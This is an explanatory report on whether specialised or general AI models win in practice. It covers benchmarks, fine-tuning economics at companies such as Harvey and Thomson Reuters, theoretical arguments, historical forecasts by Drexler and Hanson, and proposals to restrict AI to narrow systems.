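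*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair test. It compared Llama 3.1 8B with two models that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, one for physics and one for chemistry. The general model did better in every scientific field, with a particularly clear lead in physics and chemistry. The specialised models answered some questions that the general model got wrong, but these were spread about evenly across all fields. In a second comparison, against a general model with a different design but similar overall performance, the specialised models again typically failed to win in their own fields.

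The Llama models have the same origin and size, so the first comparison can show what these particular fine-tunings achieved, but not that fine-tuning fails in general. All the models were small, none could use tools, and the questions tested difficult reasoning. The physics model's developer designed it as an assistant for cosmologists, who might care more about whether it knows their literature.

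*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) shows that specialised training can work. Training the general model Qwen3-8B for chemistry, physics or multilingual tasks produced large gains in each target area. These gains were on tasks similar to the training tasks, whereas Marjanović and colleagues used a broader mixture of questions. Fine-tuning may be reliable for a known task but much less so for a whole field.

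Recent results in finance are closer than those for BloombergGPT and GPT-4. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) tested how well models predict share prices from company filings. Finance models had a small but statistically reliable lead at one time horizon and none at the other, and general Qwen models had the best individual scores. In *RealFin* (2026), general models took nearly all the top scores on accountancy and investment exams. When the researchers removed information needed to answer the questions, finance models took about a fifth of the top scores. The general models tended to guess instead of identifying the questions as incomplete.

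### Specialised agents in an auction

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) let AI agents compete in a simulated market. At each step of a task, the agents that judge themselves suited to that step bid to act, and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its own action earns. An agent can therefore make money by solving the task or by leaving it in a state that others will pay to take over. New agents with altered instructions replace those that run out of money.

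Qi and colleagues tested AI agents on financial research questions. Most agents could use only one tool, such as web search or a database of company filings, but the researchers added a generalist that could use every tool. After about 11 tasks, the number of generalists rose briefly, then fell back to one, while two kinds of specialised agent grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers think the generalist's instructions became too long and vague, while the specialised agents developed precise rules for when to act.

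All the agents ran on the same general language model and differed only in their instructions and tools. The experiment can therefore show that dividing a job among narrow roles may work better than giving one agent a long list of duties, but not that a specialised model would beat a general one. The test also used one set of questions and counted the agents of each kind, which doesn't measure how well they answered.

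In another part of the study, a single agent running on a general language model beat a program that engineers had designed for the job. The task was to arrange a neural network's calculations on a chip to save time and energy. The agent scored 43.1 on a combined measure of the two, where lower is better, compared with 80.2 for the specialised program. The market of agents did slightly better, at 39.3.

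### Data, output or speed?

The form of the output seems the weakest explanation for who wins. All the medical image tests ask for a simple label, yet MedGemma won on retina images and Gemini won on skin images. A chess move takes only a few characters to write, but language models choose moves badly. Exact formats do cause some trouble. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* reports that in 2024 GPT-4 scored 71 out of 100 at marking the names of diseases in medical papers, while the best specialised system scored 90. But a system has to learn from examples where the people who labelled the papers thought each name began and ended, so the gap is at least partly a matter of data.

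Training data explains more of the results. General models do best where the relevant knowledge is in public text, as in medical exams, programming and finance. Specialised models lead where the data consists of measurements or private records that general models have had little training on, such as protein structures, retinal scans and clicks. Language models probably play chess badly, even though millions of games are public, in large part because their developers have not trained them much on it. In 2024 DeepMind trained a network of the type used in language models on 10 million games that Stockfish had evaluated, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games without looking ahead.

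Stockfish is stronger than even that network because it is faster. In its matches with AlphaZero, it examined about 60 million positions a second, which no large language model could do. Recommendation systems also have to be fast and cheap to run, because they answer billions of requests a day.

An advantage in data is easier to lose. The developer of a general model can buy or collect the missing data, as Google did for MedGemma and YouTube, although it made a separate model each time. A direct test would be to add MedGemma's retinal scans and tissue slides to the training of a large general model. If that model caught up without getting worse at other work, it would show that the specialists' lead on those images came only from their data. A chess program or recommendation system would still be faster than a general model trained on the same data.

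## When is a specialised AI model worth building?

In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, launched Thomson, its own language model for law, tax and news. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson* (2026), the final training run cost $450,000, but the company had spent about $40 million on the project over two years.

Suppose Thomson saves its owner 5 cents a query compared with renting a general model (an invented figure). The savings would cover the training run after 9 million queries and the whole project after 800 million. The 9 million figure applies to a company that already has the staff, the data and a way to test the result. A newcomer would need closer to 800 million queries. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that about 30 scientists and engineers worked on Thomson and could draw on more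 than 3,000 legal and tax experts.

### Training, queries and changeovers

Training a model is a fixed cost, and the computing for each query is a variable cost. The developer of a general model spreads the training cost over all its customers, who usually pay per million tokens. The changeover cost is the cost of switching a trained model to a different job, which may only require writing a new prompt.

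A prompt also adds to the variable cost, because the model has to process it with every query. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, 3,000 tokens of instructions add $6,000 to the cost of a million queries. Fine-tuning the model on examples of the job costs more at the changeover, but it can lower the cost per query by making those instructions unnecessary.

Prompting can also be slow. The software company C3 AI wanted a model to write code for its own system, which public training data doesn't cover. Lorica reports that a model that could look up the documentation passed only 11% of the company's tests. Adding agents and tools raised this to around 60% for the best general models, but each response took about two minutes. C3 AI trained its own model instead.

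### What each method specialises

Fine-tuning a general model produces a specialised one. A cheap version called LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. Harvey, an American legal software company, used LoRA to turn Kimi K3, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, into a legal model called Tenet. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 practice cases, each with documents, a request from a fictional law partner and a detailed marking scheme. Training used roughly 150 GPUs for two months, which would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour.

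Thomson Reuters had tried LoRA too, but Lorica reports that the models got better at the target tasks and worse at others. For its Thomson model, the company did further training on 200 billion tokens of mixed text before fine-tuning.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs. The small model is specialised only if the examples come from one kind of task. DeepSeek, for example, distilled its R1 model into much smaller models meant for general reasoning.

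A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Thomson has 397 billion parameters but uses 17 billion at a time, according to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*. An expert need not correspond to a field such as medicine. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models use different experts for different fields, on a scale from 0 (the same pattern) to 1 (no overlap). For medical questions, a large Qwen model scored 0.58 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31. The experts are specialised, though not very much in DeepSeek's case, but the user still gets one model that answers questions in every field.

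Routing works similarly with whole models, using software to send each request to the model that seems best suited to it. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and a large one for the hardest cases. Here too, a general product may be built from specialised models.

### A sixfold yearly improvement

The formula for specialised chips can show how quickly better general models might overtake a specialised one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. They estimated that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

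If the amount of work general models do per dollar also grows sixfold each year, r is ln 6, or about 1.79. A specialised model kept for T years then needs a starting advantage of (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT). The table also includes slower and faster rates of progress.

| Yearly gain of general models | Kept six months | Kept one year | Kept two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.6 times |
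| 6-fold | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | 9.8 times |
| 20-fold | 2.3 times | 6.3 times | 67 times |

These thresholds are only illustrative, because Ho and colleagues measured the computing needed for training, and the price of a query may fall faster or more slowly. Their estimates also ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement, because only three model families had the necessary data. Google DeepMind, which sells general models, funded the study.

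The formula assumes that users get every improvement immediately. That assumption fits AI better than it fitted chips, because a company that rents a model can often switch to a new one the day it comes out.

The main objection is that the owner of a specialised model can repeat its training on each new general model. C3 AI has done this over five generations of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* says that building its specialised model took three months from the first experiments with the underlying Qwen model, and that later rebuilds could be much faster.

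A company that rebuilt its model every six months would need an advantage of only 1.6 times at the sixfold rate, but it would also need enough queries for the savings to cover the rebuilding. If each rebuild cost $1 million, including staff and testing, and each query saved 5 cents, the company would need 40 million queries a year to break even.

It also makes the specialised model depend on good open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. At sixfold a year, four months is worth a factor of 1.8, though the lower price of open models makes up for much of that. (Mozilla campaigns for open software.)

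Judging by the legal models, companies almost have to rebuild their specialised models when a better base model comes out. In a test by Artificial Analysis, reported on the Kimi website, Kimi K2.6 completed 0% of the long legal tasks in Harvey's benchmark without any error, and K3 completed 26.7%. In a separate test, Harvey's training added about 9 percentage points to K3's score. The set-ups differed, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but a company that had kept a fine-tuned K2.6 would probably have fallen behind one using K3 without fine-tuning.

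### The case for small specialised models

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Nvidia researchers argue that AI agents mostly use language models for a few repetitive jobs, such as filling in a form that another program will read. Using a large model for such work wastes its other abilities. The researchers estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning it takes only a few GPU-hours.

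The gap is smaller when the large model is a mixture of experts. Computation per token depends roughly on how many parameters the model uses for each token. A model like Thomson, which uses 17 billion, therefore needs about 2.4 times as much computation as the 7-billion model rather than 10 to 30 times as much, though it still needs far more memory.

The researchers also concede that a specialised model's servers are harder to keep busy. A small model that needs a twentieth of the computing per query costs as much per query as a large one if its server is busy 3% of the time and the large model's is busy 60%. They think newer software for sharing servers will help, but accept that the question is undecided. Several of the small models and tools they cite as evidence are Nvidia's own, although Nvidia also earns a lot from large models.

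Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue for specialised models on energy grounds in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They calculate that an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop chip uses about 3 joules to answer a 64-token prompt. A DeepSeek-R1 query in a data centre, totalling 11,500 tokens, uses about 104,000 joules (29 watt-hours). They warn that these workloads are too different to compare directly.

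Dividing by the number of tokens gives a fairer comparison. The laptop uses about 0.04 joules for each token of the prompt, and the data centre uses about 9 joules a token, so the ratio is roughly 200 instead of 35,000. The general model GPT-4o used about 3 watt-hours for the same long query, which cuts the ratio to about 20. These ratios still compare a small model with much more capable ones.

A model on the user's own device also works without a connection, avoids the delay of sending data to a server and keeps private data on the device. At 4 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on many phones. Belova and colleagues imagine a technician underground consulting a model trained on the manuals for a hydraulic system. This is an untested proposal, and they are arguing for their own research programme, in which many small expert models work together.

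Most of these benefits come from being small, and a small general model would have them too. Some general models are also much cheaper than others. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives prices of $15 per million output tokens for K3 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. A company with simple work may therefore save more by choosing a cheaper general model than by training its own. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, gives some of its "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6.

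Specialising helps most when it lets a cheap model do work that would otherwise need an expensive one. For example, Harvey trained GLM-5.2, a cheaper Chinese model, to fill in tables of facts from up to 10,000 legal documents at a time. Harvey reports that the trained model scored 3.6 points higher on answers and 12.1 points higher on citations than the strongest alternatives, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. A tenfold cost advantage would just pass the two-year threshold in the table above. But part of the saving comes from GLM-5.2's low price, and Harvey was reporting on its own product.

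### Narrowing a model is easier than broadening it

Harvey needed fewer than 2,000 practice cases to narrow a general model to legal work. Broadening a model trained only on contracts would be much harder, because teaching it chemistry, cookery, most of ordinary conversation and everything else it had missed would cost about as much as training a general model. The companies Lorica describes therefore usually started with a general model, and most kept some general text in the training so that the model wouldn't lose its other skills.

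This asymmetry makes a general model the safer choice for a company that doesn't yet know which jobs will matter. The company can start by prompting the general model, see which requests are common and then train a specialised model for those. If it starts with a specialised model, it has to guess which jobs will matter, much as a factory guesses at demand when it buys a dedicated line for a product it hasn't sold yet.

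Belova and colleagues would instead get breadth by adding experts to a group. If medical guidelines change, the owner can replace the medical model without touching the others. But their design still needs a small general-purpose model to understand the request, divide it up and combine the answers.

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a trade-off between generality, accuracy and simplicity. At a fixed level of complexity, a model can gain accuracy by giving up generality, as BloombergGPT did. GPT-4 avoided this because it was a far more complex system. A developer with a fixed budget faces the trade-off, but a buyer can escape it when somebody else has paid for the larger model. Hasan and colleagues add that the complexity remains, because companies that use general models still need people to prepare data, check answers and meet legal rules.

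### What companies have done

Harvey has changed course twice. In 2024 it used a case-law model that OpenAI had trained for it. By May 2025 it was reporting that seven general models did better than its original system on its own benchmark, and it began offering models from several suppliers. In August 2026 it announced Tenet.

The latest change was largely due to cost. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% in the first half of 2026. For every dollar of revenue, the cost of providing the service rose from about 50 cents to $1.50. Harvey's token use rose twentyfold during the year, and its suppliers charged for each token.

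The margin became positive again after Tenet's launch, but this is weak evidence for specialising. Harvey changed its use of AI in other ways at the same time and still described Tenet as a research preview. Some of the saving may have come from using cheaper general models.

Other companies differ widely in how much work they give their own models. Constantin reports that Decagon, which sells AI for customer service, sends 80% of queries to its own models. Thomson Reuters' own model, Thomson, handles only 5 to 10% of the AI work in the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, according to Lorica. It mainly reviews large collections of similar documents, while general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do much of the rest. Both uses fit the volume rule from factories, since customer service and document review involve huge numbers of similar requests.

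There is little evidence on the market as a whole. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, a backer of Anthropic, found in 2024 that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of the models they used in their products. The figure predates most of the cases described here and is a share of models rather than queries. The recent examples are also a biased sample, because companies are more likely to announce a new model than to announce that they have given one up.

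Suppliers of general models dispute how far the shift will go. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs its Opus model for the hardest tasks. OpenAI is moving into the specialised market, with products for chip design and life sciences, according to The News International's *OpenAI pushes specialized AI into chip design* (2026).

Some companies also want their own models so that they depend less on a supplier that might become a competitor. Constantin gives the example of Anthropic, which cut off the coding company Windsurf while developing its own coding product. A company worried about this could run an unmodified open model, so this is more a reason to own a model than to specialise one.

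### General models that make specialised ones

A general model can write a dedicated program to take over a repetitive job. Suppose using a model to read the total from an invoice costs 1 cent, and writing and testing a program to do the same costs $50. If the program costs almost nothing to run, but 5% of invoices have unusual layouts and must go back to the model, the program pays for itself after about 5,300 invoices.

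When a job is too varied for an ordinary program, the general model can train a small model instead. The Nvidia researchers set out the steps:

1. Record the requests an agent sends to the large model, and the answers.
2. Remove private information.
3. Group similar requests to find the jobs that come up often.
4. Fine-tune a small model for each job on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, if necessary by having it imitate the large model's answers.
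5. Repeat as the work changes.

The company has already paid for the answers during its normal work, so the examples cost little extra. However, some suppliers' contracts forbid customers to use a model's outputs to train competing models.

Harvey used general models both to write training material and to mark Tenet's work. It compared several models for the marking and chose Kimi K2.6, which was older and cheaper than the model Harvey was training. Examples generated by a general model can also help train another general model. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the early training data for its Inkling model.

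Specialised models also make general ones more useful. Belova and colleagues point out that a language model is bad at predicting a protein's shape but can call AlphaFold to do it. Harvey likewise designed two models as tools that Tenet can call, one that reviews documents and one that draws on a law firm's past cases.

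## Does this history predict whether advanced AI will be general?

A general model that calls AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape can be described as a general system using a tool, or as a network of specialised services with a language model at the front. Forecasts of advanced AI have differed in much the same way for nearly twenty years.

### Services, parts and agents

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected companies to develop separate AI services for jobs such as translation, engineering design and driving, and other AI systems to develop new services as people asked for them. He argued mainly that no single job needs every ability. A translation system might benefit from knowing chemistry and philosophy, but not from being able to develop AI. He also thought that limits on time, information and computing would prevent any system from being competent at everything.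 Since the services together could do whatever a single general agent could, he saw "no compelling value" in building the agent.

Four years later, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed this forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he pointed out that developers still adapt these models to particular jobs with extra training or prompts, and concluded that "Generality facilitates specialization". This conclusion fits legal models such as Harvey's Tenet well, but it is a weaker forecast than the original, because even a general chatbot counts as specialised once someone prompts it for one job.

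The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar forecast from economic history. In 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, in blog posts that later became a book. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might discover something basic about intelligence, use it to improve its own system and quickly overtake everybody else. Hanson thought that intelligence consisted of a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, so no single discovery would matter very much and many firms would each supply some of the parts.

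They disagreed partly about what Hanson calls lumpiness, or how much of a field's progress comes from a few big advances. In *How lumpy AI services* (2019), Hanson recalls Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would take over each industry, and that these monopolists would merge into a few firms running everything. He sees a similar mistake in fears of a single dominant AI. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he adds that very lumpy advances are rare, and so are technologies that broadly improve abilities.

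Language models are evidence against one half of Hanson's forecast, because a single training method produced translation, programming and legal knowledge without developers having to build each as a separate part. The other half has held up fairly well, since several companies sell general models of similar ability and none has left the others far behind for long. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* also records his view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks far too long, given what general models can do in mathematics and programming.

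In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, asked whether AIs will be tools, which only give people information, or agents, which act on their own. This is a different question from whether AI will be general, because either kind can be general or specialised. A self-driving car is a specialised agent, and a chatbot that only answers questions is a general tool. Branwen argued that tools would be less intelligent and less valuable than agents. A person has to approve whatever a tool proposes, which takes time. An agent can also choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, so it may learn faster.

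One reply is that language models learned most of what they know by predicting text, without acting, so a large tool could do the difficult thinking for a simple agent. Developers now train models to predict text first, then have them practise tasks by trial and error. Branwen was right about the demand for agents, at least. *Aren't AIs just tools*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are pursuing agents because their users want them. But the success of agents is weak evidence for general systems, since a company could also assemble an agent from specialised parts.

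### The argument for specialising

A more recent paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), uses mathematics as well as history to argue that the AI that predicts how proteins fold should not be the one that folds our laundry. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author.

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no method of searching for solutions does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A similar result for prediction is easy to check. Suppose a test has four yes-or-no questions, and a program sees the answers to the first three before guessing the fourth. There are 16 possible answer keys. Whatever the first three answers are, exactly two keys fit them, one ending in yes and one in no. Every way of guessing is therefore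 right half the time, averaged over all the keys. One program can beat another only if some keys are more likely than others and its guesses fit the more likely ones.

But most of the problems in that average have no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about share many patterns, including grammar, arithmetic and the laws of physics, and a method that suits those patterns can do well at thousands of tasks. The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything computable, but it has little bearing on whether one model could be best at medicine, law and programming.

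Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people are general. Magnus Carlsen, they say, is good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary computer can play far better. When LeCun made this argument publicly in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis claimed only that a brain, like a Turing machine, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence, because real brains have limited time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

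Neither side's argument helps much in predicting which AI systems people will build. As with early computers, being universal in principle does not make a machine fast or cheap enough to compete. The "tiny fraction" is a fraction of all possible functions, almost all of which are useless. For example, a rule that turns 30 yes-or-no inputs into one answer has to cover about a billion combinations. A typical rule of this kind can't be described more briefly than by listing all billion answers, so no machine could learn many of them.

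The argument from limited resources is more relevant. A developer who spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks spends almost nothing on each, as Goldfeder and colleagues point out. For a finite number of useful tasks, the result depends on how much they share. Suppose developers have $100 million to cover ten fields. Ten separate models would get $10 million each. A single general model could instead spend $60 million on training that helps in every field and $4 million on each field. If a dollar of common training is worth e dollars of specialised training to each field, then each field gets the equivalent of

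60e + 4 million dollars.

This is more than $10 million if e is above 0.1. With N fields, the general model is better if e is above 1/N, however much of the budget goes to common training (assuming each extra dollar helps as much as the last). So common training doesn't have to be very useful to any one field. But if a single field is valuable enough to get the whole $100 million, a specialised model will be better at it unless common training helps that field more than training on the field itself.

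A further drawback of generality is negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a model worse at another. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, and its error on a task is the square of the distance between that number and the best value for the task. If the best values for two tasks are 1 and 3, a model trained on both will settle on 2 and have an error of 1 on each. Two separate models would have no error. But a larger model with two adjustable numbers, and some way to tell the tasks apart, could use one number for each task and avoid the conflict. Training on many tasks can also help, as it did with the Toyota Research Institute's robots.

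Goldfeder and colleagues see the use of mixture-of-experts models as a tacit admission of this problem. But these models are better evidence for specialised components than for specialised products.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton observed that methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. This seems to count against specialising. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton's observation, but they distinguish engineers' knowledge of a field from a model's focus on it. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, while the model still benefits from being only for proteins. With AlphaZero, for example, DeepMind used one learning method but trained a separate network for each game.

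The distinction is sound, but it leaves out who pays for the computing. Sales of a general model to every industry may pay for far more computing power than sales of a model for one field, which would be a large advantage if computing power matters as much as Sutton thought. Microprocessors' wider market gave them the same advantage over Cray's vector machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of general intelligence with what they call "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such an AI could learn to beat people at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, and they expect it to combine several kinds of model. But if a user could switch it among all those tasks, it would be a general-purpose machine in the ordinary sense, so part of their dispute with Hassabis is about the word "general".

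### When one model can match every specialist

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, offers a theorem in favour of general models. Some of a language model's error in predicting the next token is unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, or excess error, comes from treating situations alike when they call for different predictions. (This assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it does draw.) Let Δₜ be a model's excess error on task t, and suppose the model faces an equal mixture of T tasks. If it draws the same distinctions in every task, its excess error on the mixture is the average

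Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T) / T.

None of these errors can be negative, so if Δ is zero, every Δₜ is zero too. The general model then matches the best possible specialist at every task. It also beats a specialist at any task that depends on a distinction the specialist ignores.

The theorem needs the extra assumption that the model draws the same distinctions in every task, because Dalla Riva defines a model's distinctions by how it behaves on a given set of prompts. Under that definition, a model that told two situations apart in tax questions but not in contract questions would count as distinguishing them on the mixture. It could have no excess error on the mixture and still have some on contracts.

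Having no excess error at all is much harder, and limited capacity can make it impossible. Suppose there are four types of customer, and a small model can sort them into only two groups. One task requires separating types 1 and 2 from types 3 and 4, and another requires separating 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. A specialist for either task needs two groups, but a general model needs four. If it has only two, it will make avoidable mistakes on at least one of the tasks. Dalla Riva proves more generally that if no model of a given kind can draw every distinction the mixture of tasks requires, some excess error is unavoidable. A specialist of the same size may have none on its own task.

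However, the capacity a general model needs may grow fairly slowly. Ten independent yes-or-no distinctions produce 1,024 groups, but a model can represent all 1,024 with ten yes-or-no features.

Limited capacity is likely to hurt a general model most in fields that are rare in its training data. Dalla Riva analyses a simplified case in which a model keeps a distinction only if it improves the model's average prediction by more than a penalty for added complexity. Suppose that telling two eye diseases apart improves predictions on questions about retinas by 0.5 units, and the penalty is 0.02. A model trained only on retinas will keep the distinction. If questions about retinas make up only 1% of a general model's training, the average improvement is 0.005, and the model will drop it. This could help explain MedGemma's lead on retinal scans, but so could a lack of data. Dalla Riva does not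 claim that real training follows this rule exactly.

The paper's experiments used only very small language models, but one experiment suggests that a general model may not need much data from a field. Dalla Riva trained models on computer code and measured how much more predictable valid code was to them than code with scrambled brackets. There was no difference for a model trained on code without brackets. The model scored 0.46 when a tenth of its training code had brackets and 0.78 when all of it did.

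The theorem also leaves out the cost and speed of running a model, and speed is a large part of Stockfish's advantage at chess. A model may represent the right distinction internally but fail to use it with the computing available for one answer. Dalla Riva treats this as a separate source of error that the theorem doesn't limit.

### How far the analogy with earlier machines holds

In some ways, generality suits AI better than it suited earlier machines. Unlike the home motor, a general model can do many jobs at once, because a company can run thousands of copies of it.

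What one copy learns can also improve all the others. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developer can pool millions of miles of driving a day to train the next version. Farmers' experience with tractors reached other farms much more slowly, through new designs. The ability to copy a model also weakens Hanson's comparison with firms. People specialise partly because nobody has time to learn every trade, whereas the developer of a general model can train it in many trades and copy the result.

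An AI model is cheap to copy, like other software, but every answer it gives uses computing power and energy, so its running costs are more like those of machinery.

The biggest difference from earlier machines is that a general model can choose, design and run specialised tools. Toolmakers used general-purpose machine tools to build dedicated ones, but people had to recognise the need and draw the designs. A general model can do both, and it doesn't have to be good at the task the tool performs. If a suitable tool exists or is easy to make, the generality penalty shrinks to the effort of choosing the tool and checking its output.

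The best historical comparison for advanced AI may therefore be with engineers rather than their machines. Engineers could still work on many kinds of problem while the equipment they designed became more specialised. If AI develops the same way, a general model might receive every request while specialised programs do 95% of the calculations. Whether general or specialised systems had won would then depend on whether we counted requests or calculations.

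People also disagree about which part of history to use. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely disagreements about the history of technology. They trace one side back to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also expects exponential growth, because he thinks a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off.

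Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the overall curve will also level off. But sceptics' curves can be wrong too. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and predicted that use would level off at about 72% of the population. When Fisher and Severini wrote, it had reached about 92% in the United States and was still rising.

Fisher and Severini think science cannot settle whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, or whether technological progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Forecasts of whether AI will be general or specialised, which they do not discuss, also depend on the choice of precedent. Someone who starts from the microprocessor will expect one general design to spread into everything, while someone who starts from the electric motor will expect many sizes and types, each for its own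 job.

Their pessimism applies more to claims about AI in fifty years than to claims about the next two years. Researchers can test whether a general model has caught up with MedGemma on retinal scans, and people on both sides could record their predictions beforehand.

### Proposals to build only narrow AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI want developers to build only narrow systems, or only tools that cannot act on their own. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but objects that researchers will build agents anyway. It also considers the opposite policy of speeding up work on agents, so that they arrive before the planning tools they could use become too powerful.

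Whether a rule against general systems would hold depends partly on how much performance people would lose by following it, which varies by field. A laboratory that only needs protein structures loses little or nothing by using AlphaFold instead of a general system. A software company would probably lose much more, because its customers describe what they want in ordinary language and expect the programmer to understand their business. General models have also already overtaken a system that OpenAI specialised for programming contests.

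Suppose a company that breaks a rule restricting general models has a 10% chance of paying a $20 million fine, so the expected cost is $2 million. A company that would gain $1 million from a general model has a financial reason to obey, but one that would gain $50 million does not. The same rule could therefore work in one industry and fail in another. Better narrow systems would make the rule easier to enforce, because they would reduce the gain from breaking it.

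A rule would also have to say whether developers may train a general model first and narrow it afterwards. Many of today's specialised language models began as general ones, so banning general models would remove the starting point for many narrow ones. If the rule allowed developers to keep general models for this purpose, someone could still misuse or steal the originals.

Regulators would also have to consider what narrow systems can do together. Drexler's services are meant to be collectively as capable as a general AI, and he accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A regulator could approve every component and still end up with a general system. A rule about breadth would also need limits on particular abilities, because some narrow systems are dangerous on their own. For example, a model that can only design proteins might help somebody design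 a toxin.
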